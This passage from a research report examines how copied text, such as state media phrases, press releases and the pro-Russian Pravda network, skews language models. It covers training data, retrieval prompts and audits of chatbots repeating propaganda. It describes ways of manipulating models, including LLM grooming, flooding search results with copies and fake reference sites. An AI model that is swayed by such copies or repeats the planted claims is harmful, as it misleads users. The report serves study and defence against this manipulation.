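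Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, reported on a replication with current models in a blog post (Messing, 2026). He reported a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, and found that every current model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state media phrases at much higher rates than the older ones had. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing its answers between languages would understate its slant. The replication shows that the pattern persists in newer models, but it is not an independent check on the methods because the same team used the same methods.

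This can happen without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, a member of the team, said in the university's article that the findings are not evidence that AI companies tried to please governments, or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. She added that chatbots now give powerful groups a new reason to think strategically about what they publish.

### Copying or content

The pretraining experiment on state media did not test the effect of copying. Waight and colleagues removed duplicates from both sets of news articles before matching them, so exact copies do not explain why the scripted set had a stronger effect. Its articles may have been more favourable to the government or repeated stock phrases more often. The two sets may also have covered different events, because the articles were matched on broad topics such as local politics.

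Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. The first two conditions both involve repetition, but the team did not vary them separately. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggested that public health bodies can influence models similarly, so the pattern isn't specific to propaganda.

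Researchers could separate the effects of copying and content by training one model on a hundred copies of a report, a second on a hundred rewrites of it, and a third on a hundred reports from separate investigations of the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested something like the first two but not the third, because every document about a false claim came from the same invented story. Independent reports would usually differ more in their details than rewrites do. If the results on variety carry over, a model trained on independent reports might apply the claim more widely, but would answer a direct question about it in much the same way.

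## Copies in a model's prompt, from 2023

Standard retrievers rank passages by relevance without checking for duplicates, so copies of one press release can fill several places in a chatbot's prompt. The copies have almost the same wording, so they get almost the same score. If one ranks near the top, the others usually do too.

Suppose a system keeps the five highest-scoring passages. Twelve newspapers have printed one agency story, which scores 0.90 on each site. A local paper has done its own reporting, which contradicts the story and scores 0.85. All five passages are copies of the agency story, and the model never receives the local report. If the system kept thirteen passages, the model would receive twelve copies of the story and the local report. Its answer would then depend on how it responds to repetition.

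### Early tests with conflicting passages

Some systems use majority vote, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and the system picks the most common answer, much as AskMSR tallied phrases. Ge, Wu and colleagues point out in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) that this fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. Many other systems put all the passages in one prompt and have the model write a single answer. Researchers can then learn how the model weighs the passages only by editing them and seeing how the answer changes.

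Studies by Jian Xie and colleagues (first released in 2023) and Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to give the answer that appeared more often in their prompts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compares this to the bandwagon effect in people. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) found that a page's relevance to the question influenced models more than signs of its reliability.

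Ge and Wu's team turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the questions. In one case, Iran's Mehr News Agency carried a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over the president's comments on Islamist terrorism, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial. Giving models background on each source's credibility improved their answers.

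### How the named source affects the answer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented the facts so that a model couldn't rely on its training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional entity, such as a person, building or product, and the tables differed in only one value. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers then asked the model for the date, with the two values as options A and B.

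Each table could have a heading that named an invented source, such as a town's civil registry, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The team measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 50% when neither table names a source, and 65% when a registry supplies that date and a social media user supplies the other. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. The team used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since many models favour an option because of its position.

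All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, government bodies ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers also had an advantage. The effect disappeared when the team relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so it wasn't just a response to large numbers.

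### Separating repetition from majority

A second passage supporting an answer adds both another supporter and more repeated text, so an experiment that only adds passages can't separate their effects. Schuster and colleagues separated them by setting a government agency, the most favoured type of source, against social media users, the least favoured. They presented the users' version in three ways.

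| How the users' version appeared | Users named | Copies of the table | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| One table that named both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

The last column shows how far the models' preferences moved from the baseline, in which one user's version was set against the government agency's. The shift depended almost entirely on how often the table appeared, rather than on how many users supported it. All 13 models favoured the users' version when two users each supplied a table, and all but the largest Llama model did when one user's table appeared twice. When a single table named both users, the models still favoured the government's version.

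One user's repeated table had nearly the same effect as tables from two users. It is reasonable to give little weight to a single table with two people named at the top, since they may have written it together, but this doesn't explain the effect of the repeated table. People show a milder form of this pattern, responding more to the number of posts than to the number of people posting.

Models usually preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source, but they mostly chose the unsourced table when it appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither version had a source, so naming a source did reduce it somewhat.

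### Instructions and fine-tuning as remedies

The team first tried telling the models to identify which sources supported each option and to assess their credibility before deciding. This moved answers back towards the more credible source, and it worked better against one user's repeated table than against tables from two users. In most cases it did not restore the original ranking. A stronger version added "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." Among the Gemma, Llama and OLMo models, only the largest Llama then returned to its original ranking.

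When the team asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables, the answers mostly agreed with the models' earlier choices and were more decisive. So the models could make the judgement that the instruction required, but they did not apply it consistently to a prompt with repeated text.

The other remedy was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a specific task. The team started with Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and kept an unchanged copy as a reference. They trained the model to answer prompts with a repeated table the way the reference copy answered the same prompts without the repeat. A second training goal kept its answers to ordinary prompts close to the reference copy's. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card. The team tested the model on entities, government bodies and social media users that it had not seen in training.

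In the version published in July 2026, Schuster and colleagues report that the method reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Another version of the paper gives 99.8% and 88.8%, but the largest reduction in that version, from 45.7 points to 1.0, works out at 97.8%. The exact benefit is therefore uncertain, though both versions report a large benefit. In the version with the higher figures, the best results came from combining the fine-tuned model with the instruction about credibility.

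The method teaches a model to give repeated text less weight, whatever the reason for the repetition. In the version with the higher figures, the fine-tuned model also treated two tables from two users more like one table naming both users. That is right if one user copied the other, but it discards evidence if they checked separately. The experiment included no independent reports, so it couldn't measure this loss. It also tested only exact copies of tables, not rewrites.

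### Judging claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues, who measured copying in news articles, also tested how it affects judges, which are models that decide whether a claim is true. They used four judges: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion parameters), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each prompt contained a claim, one or more news reports, and an instruction for the judge to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False. Each report was a single line with the name of an invented outlet and the claim, for example that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted as true.

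| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Five identical copies from five outlets | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten identical copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

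All four judges accepted lies and truths about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the figures measure how strongly the reports influenced each judge, not its skill at spotting falsehoods. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the lies.

Copies had a large effect on the two smaller models. Showing three copies of a report instead of one changed Llama 3.2's answer from False to True on 52 of the 80 claims, and phi4's on 55, with no changes in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

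Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to wording. It accepted every claim that had three differently worded reports, significantly more than it accepted with three identical copies. A model that discounts exact copies but gives full weight to reworded ones is easy to mislead.

The outlets' names affected the smaller models' acceptance rates. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, which was between its rates for one report and for three outlets. Using the names Reuters, AP and BBC News did not increase acceptance, and for identical copies it lowered phi4's rate from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. Rival agencies rarely publish the same sentence, so the identical wording may have reduced acceptance.

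Llama 3.2's result differs from what Schuster and colleagues found with the same 3-billion-parameter model. They asked it to choose between two rival values in the prompt, and a second copy from the same user was enough for it to favour that user's version. Metales and colleagues instead asked whether a single claim was true. Repetition may be enough to make the model prefer one value over another but not to make it call a claim true. Metales and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have contributed to the difference.

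### Why ten copies did less than three

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. To see whether the longer prompt was responsible, the team hid three copies among seven reports on other subjects. phi4 accepted 93%, so length doesn't explain its drop with ten copies. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40%, about the same as with ten copies. Some of phi4's drop occurred because the team counted answers that reached the length limit before giving a verdict as rejections. Without those answers, its rate with ten copies was 61%, still well below 90%. The team did not establish what caused the rest of the drop.

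The True-or-False format also affects the numbers, because a judge given one unverified report may have no good answer. The team therefore repeated some tests with a third option, Unsure.

| Judge and reports shown | True | Unsure | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one report | 33% | 68% | 0% |
| phi4, three copies | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one report | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three copies | 59% | 41% | 0% |
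| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three different wordings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Copies still moved both judges towards True, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the effect looks larger than in the two-option test. Unsure is a suitable answer to a single unverified report, but both judges stopped giving it for many claims once copies were added.

Existing knowledge gave the models some protection against lies that contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of these lies without reports, 16% with three copies and 31% with three different wordings. Under the same conditions, it accepted 6%, 11% and 41% of legitimate updates to known facts. Making a judge more resistant to new claims would therefore block some true news as well as lies.

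### Telling the judge where the reports came from

If a model can't tell that three reports are copies, a system could state this in the prompt. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. In other versions, they added either a false note that the reports were independent or a table that listed the same numbered wire story as the origin of every report, with no advice on how to use that information. The percentages are again the share of the 80 lies that each judge accepted.

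| What the prompt said about the reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, no note | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Ten copies, note that they are one source | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |
| Three copies, false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Three copies, table showing one origin | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
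| Three wordings, note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The note did not significantly change the answers of Llama 3.2 or phi4. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had little effect on phi4. The note had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the copies were identical, but almost none when the reports were worded differently. Falsely claiming that copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any judge, so a deceiver would have gained little by doing it.

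Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. If three copies amount to one source, they should count the same as one report, and Gemini accepted 64% of claims after one report. With the note it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people.

Rejecting such reports would be a serious problem, because much true news also reaches readers through a single agency. An accurate note that reports share a source would then lead the judge to reject true news, and a false note could discredit independent reports. Labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, with nothing else in the prompt changed, cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%.

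Part of this fault came from the answer options. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer Unsure, it did so for every claim with a one-source note and for 89% of claims with one report and no note. Its answers in the two situations were therefore much closer than when it had to give a verdict.

### Repeated messages in arithmetic

Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models combine outside evidence with answers they already favour in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. In a typical problem, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a calculator message in the prompt gives 137. They measured the model's support for each possible answer before and after adding the calculator's message.

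They describe the change in terms of log odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than another. In simplified form,

log odds after the message = w × log odds before + push of the message

Under Bayes' rule, the weight w on earlier evidence is 1, so each new message adds to the full total. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose w is 0.5, the model starts with no preference, and each message adds 10 to the log odds. The log odds are 10 after one message, 0.5 × 10 + 10 = 15 after two and 17.5 after three. They never pass 20, however many messages arrive.

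The experiments fit the general pattern. When a user's statement followed a tool's result, or the reverse, the second message added less than its effect alone would predict, and later messages had more influence than earlier ones. The formula gives earlier evidence less weight whether or not the messages share an origin, so it would discount dependent sources but also undercount independent ones.

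Exact repeats had even less effect than the formula predicts. The team showed nine models the same wrong result from one tool once, twice, four times and eight times. The table gives the shift in log odds for four of them, including those with the largest rise and the largest fall.

| Model | One message | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
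| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

Eight repeats of a message from the same tool changed the shift by between −18% and +27% compared with a single message, so models gave almost no extra weight to the copies. Eight independent messages of equal strength should produce eight times the shift of one.

The arithmetic and repeated-table tests had very different conditions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the arithmetic test, no other message in the prompt disputed the repeated one, and the first message had already changed the odds by a factor of at least two million. Further copies could therefore have little effect on the answer, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash and its single report. Schuster and colleagues set the repeated table against a conflicting table with an equally plausible value, so a smaller effect could reverse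 the answer. Kawada and Kellis tested repetition only on arithmetic, and every repeat came from the same tool, whereas copies on the web usually appear under different names.

### Errors the model already favours

Kawada and Kellis also found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it already tends to give. For each problem, they compared the wrong answer that a model gave most often with other wrong answers. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time.

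This could make copied claims on the web more influential, because one press release can reach a model twice. Copies in the training data may make its claim more probable, and more copies may then appear in the prompt. Even a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would count the press release twice if it treated the retrieved pages as new evidence. The arithmetic experiments suggest this risk but did not test it, because they did not trace the models' errors to their training text.

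Another of their findings helps explain why instructions have limited effect. The team gave twelve models logic problems, each with a proposed solution that broke at least one of the rules. When asked only to check the solutions, with room to show their working, eleven models rejected at least 90% and the twelfth rejected 73%. When asked to solve the problems with the same wrong solutions in the prompt, the models still adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Similarly, a model may be able to recognise that several reports share an origin, yet the repeated reports may still influence its answer.

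### From test prompts to agents that search

The experiments on repetition gave each model a fixed prompt. An agent that runs its own searches chooses which results to open, so its preferences affect which reports reach the prompt. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* describes tests of twelve models from six providers on tasks such as recommending news and selecting research papers. Several models consistently favoured particular named sources. This preference could outweigh the content, and it persisted despite instructions to avoid it. The study did not test copies, but an agent that favours well-known outlets could easily open the same news agency story on several of their sites.

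An agent could also do better than the models in these tests, because the prompts left out most of the clues about an article's origin. Real articles often credit an agency, quote the same official or link to a press release, but the reports in the judge experiment were single sentences with none of these. The tables in *Whose Facts Win?* named a source but did not say where it got its information, and the models had to choose A or B without reasoning first or declining to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before it judged a claim, but only with the smallest reasoning allowance Google offered.

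The judges were also small or no longer current. Llama 3.2 and phi4 date from 2024 and the Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. Their results differed so much that they are a poor guide to newer models. The same three copies raised phi4's acceptance by 69 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 12. The same note had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 but led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject everything.

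## Networks of copied sites and audits of chatbots, from 2024

In the experiments with repeated tables and invented news reports, researchers put the copies in the prompt themselves. On the open web, copies affect a chatbot's answer only if someone publishes them, a search engine returns them and the chatbot relies on them. The best-documented attempt to fill the web with copies is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. Since 2025, several organisations have tested how often chatbots repeat claims from this network or other Russian sources, with results ranging from 5% to about 70% of answers.

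### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth" and appears in many of the sites' addresses. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. About 40 are in Russian and have names that suggest local news from Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 target Europe in languages including French, Czech and Irish, and about 30 target other regions. The rest cover themes such as NATO or Donald Trump.

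Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also found a link to a Crimean IT company.

The sites only republish and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated their output at 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism and disinformation, instead gives a total of 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014.

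DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) follows one story through the network. In early February 2026, more than twenty of the sites carried articles in several languages about a supposed call between Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Belgian prime minister Bart De Wever. According to the articles, Zelenskyy had described the front lines as "catastrophic" and admitted that Ukraine had run out of soldiers. None of the articles offered evidence. Shingling would not link the translations, because they share no wording.

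Hilltop's affiliation test would treat NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com as one owner's sites because they share a domain. It would connect News-Kiev.ru and Donetsk-News.ru, which have unrelated names, only if their IP addresses were close.

Links from other people's sites also give the network some standing. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. ISD found hundreds of other web pages that link to the network, including some on NewsGuard's site. Basic PageRank would count a critic's link in the network's favor, like any other link.

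### What the network is for

The operators have not explained their aim, so researchers infer it. The sites have very few readers. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and 1,006 for another, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 followers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was probably software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing claims in bulk so that language models will absorb them.

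NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told Russian officials at a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but NewsGuard does not present Dougan as an operator of the network. Low readership may also have other explanations, since automatic translation costs little and a contractor paid to produce articles may not care who reads them.

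DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in the Common Crawl web archive. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of roughly two billion pages, they would be one page in 50,000, but their share of the pages on a narrow topic could be far larger.

Archived pages don't necessarily reach a model. DFRLab tested this with the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Given the opening of an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common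 Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The number of copies may explain the contrast, since one article had many copies while the 10,000 pages were mostly different texts. Meta may also have filtered out one site and not the other. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models' answers, but nobody can yet test this on a large open model trained after the network's expansion. The experiment with Chinese state media used text in much higher concentrations.

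### Leaked plans for reference sites

There is written evidence that a different Russian operation intended to influence chatbots. In 2026 journalists obtained internal files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin disinformation. For the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

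The plans describe reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would supply search engines and chatbots with favourable material. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, found that one project, aimed at Germany, was a "self-filling knowledge base" that already held more than 200,000 pages. Its targets included editing 100 articles a month for search engines and "training" six AI platforms a month. Another proposal called for a copy of Wikipedia about Armenia, with pro-Russian passages added to its most popular pages, two months before the country's election in June 2026.

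A site called the World Center for Strategic Studies published rewrites of real research. One of them summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations but added the conclusion that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. A reader who noticed the resemblance might trust the rewrite because its source is a respected institute. Copy detection based on shared errors would not find this link, because the rewriter introduced the error.

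The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they thought so, and Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. Almost all had been on one Russian server. But many of the files have no named author, and Laine and colleagues could not always tell whether a plan came from the agency or from the Russian presidential administration.

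Plans are also weak evidence of results. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, but their hosting company suspended them on 9 June 2026, and the prime minister the campaign attacked won the election decisively. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubted that copies of the encyclopedia could last without many editors to update them. A firm reporting to its funders also has reason to exaggerate. The practice extends beyond Russia. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israel-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays aimed at chatbots.

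### What the audits tested

NewsGuard audited ten chatbots using 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: an innocent question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources.

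*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 plain yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's list, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details found only in the network's own stories. In April 2025 the team put each question to each chatbot eight times, four times in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, only four used the citation to support the claim, ten presented the claim as one side of conflicting reports, and most of the rest warned that it was unverified or linked it to disinformation. One answer identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

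ISD's audit measured how often chatbots cited any source connected to the Russian state, such as RT or sites tied to intelligence agencies. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of 300 answers from four chatbots cited at least one such source. The questions were in five languages and covered five subjects, including peace talks and refugees. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network.

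Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded an organisation in 2021 that calls itself the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Researchers at the think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

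The highest figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index, which deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticised earlier audits for using few questions and being unclear about how they chose them. They wrote a program that samples documented propaganda and news items, turns them into questions and assesses the answers of five models. The models gave propaganda-aligned answers and cited propaganda outlets substantially less often than the small audits had suggested, and did so particularly rarely for questions like those people ordinarily ask about Ukraine.

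| Audit | Questions | Models | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, put in three ways | 10 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 4 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| | | | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | 4 | Citing any source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
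| Nilsson-Julien on Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one organisation, in three languages | 5 | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics chosen as data voids | 2 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| | | | Presenting the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Automated sample from propaganda and news | 5 | Matching propaganda, omitting context or citing propaganda outlets | Much lower than in small audits |

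### Why the numbers differ

The wording of a question has a large effect on chatbots' answers. In ISD's audit, the same chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded support for a fixed opinion. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were worded as if a claim were true or were designed to extract misinformation. When its testers asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Zelenskyy had banned Donald Trump's social media platform. Alyukov's team asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers cited the Pravda network. The wording may not be the only reason for the difference, because NewsGuard had published its report by then, which gave search engines a page that refuted the claim.

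The choice of topic matters at least as much. GDI's 70% applies to subjects that almost no other pages cover, and most questions people ask are not about such subjects. If one question in a thousand fell into a data void and chatbots repeated a false claim in 70% of those cases, data voids would lead to false claims in 0.07% of all answers. Greene and Shapiro's result for ordinary questions fits this explanation. GDI's figure is still useful for someone who has just read a rumour and asks a chatbot about it.

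The audits also counted different things as failures. NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim and only urged caution, whereas Alyukov's team counted answers that confirmed the claim. GDI's 70% includes answers that a careful reader would find helpful. For example, when asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral stated the capture as fact in at least one of its eight answers to the same question.

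A chatbot may reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry when answering a question about a Russian accusation, without presenting the accusation as true. A chatbot can also repeat a claim without any visible citation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in Alyukov's audit but never cited a Pravda site. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing links, so GDI's team had to read the answers to see where the claims came from.

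The number of answers can also make an audit look larger than it is. Alyukov's 416 answers came from 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, and three of the four chatbots changed their verdict on a claim in only 3–4% of comparisons between repeated runs. Eight nearly identical answers from one chatbot add little evidence, just as eight copies of a news agency story add little to the original. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from five pairings, and Copilot cited the network every time it answered three of the questions.

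Results also depend on the version of the model. In a small additional test in Britain, Alyukov's team found that 10% of Grok-3's answers supported disinformation, while none of Grok-2's did. OpenAI objected to the Demos audit because it tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which had since been retired and had never been the public ChatGPT. At about the time of its own audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

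### Data voids as a rival explanation

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids, topics on which a search finds few other pages. No chatbot cited the network when asked about three widely covered claims, including whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that many outlets have debunked. When the team asked the same question about Armenia, Copilot cited the network in all eight answers.

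An invented event, such as the capture of a village, starts out as a void because journalists don't report that a village has not changed hands. Publishers also contribute to voids by restricting access to their reporting. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, notes that leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

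The differences between chatbots also suggest that the citations came from the search step. The Copilot mode the team tested runs on the same model as ChatGPT-4o, but Copilot cited the network in 28 of 104 answers and ChatGPT in none. Microsoft may have adjusted the model, but the simplest explanation is that the two products retrieved different search results or chose differently among them. If the network had influenced the model through its training data, both products would probably show that influence.

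Still, a data void and a flood of copies are compatible explanations. A network that translates everything will cover obscure claims along with famous ones, and where nobody else has written about a subject, its copies may be the only pages a search returns. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, which the network does not do. That argument concerns the operators' intent, but indiscriminate copying could fill voids unintentionally.

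To see what the audits can establish, suppose a claim appears on either one page or 20 copied pages, and either no pages or five independent ones contradict it. The table shows how often a chatbot would repeat the claim under four possible explanations.

| Explanation | One page, none against | 20 copies, none against | One page, five against | 20 copies, five against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of competing pages matters | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
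| Only repetition matters | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Repetition matters, but only in a void | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Copies push competing pages out of the prompt | Often | Often | Rarely | Often |

If the network runs most of its stories on many sites, audits of its claims cover mainly the second and fourth columns. Alyukov's results show citations for obscure claims but none for famous ones, which fits the first and third explanations and counts against the other two. The results can't show whether a single page would have been enough, because the first and third explanations differ only in the first column.

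None of the six audits was designed to vary the number of copies. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had spread and varied the prompts. Alyukov's team varied how much other coverage a claim had, and ISD varied the subject, wording and language. The Demos audit comes closest to the first column, since its 50 claims came from ten articles by one organisation. All five models cited that organisation favourably at least once, which suggests that many copies are not necessary for a favourable citation. But other sites republish the organisation's material, so its claims may have appeared on many pages.

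GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude by comparing 34 matched answers with and without it. The list cut the number of answers that drew on results from those sites from 30 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to rule out a real effect. If the same claims were available on unlisted sites, blocking the listed ones would change the sources and leave the answers much as they were. ISD saw how this can happen when ChatGPT, answering prompts in Italian, Spanish and German, cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article.

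### An experiment that would separate copies from voids

A direct test would vary the two quantities in the table independently. Researchers would invent several hundred claims about fictional places and people and write pages about them. They would connect the chatbot's search tool to a private collection of these pages, which would also keep the false claims off the web. Each claim would have 1, 5 or 20 copied pages in favour and 0, 1 or 5 independent pages against. Each question would be neutral and concern a different claim.

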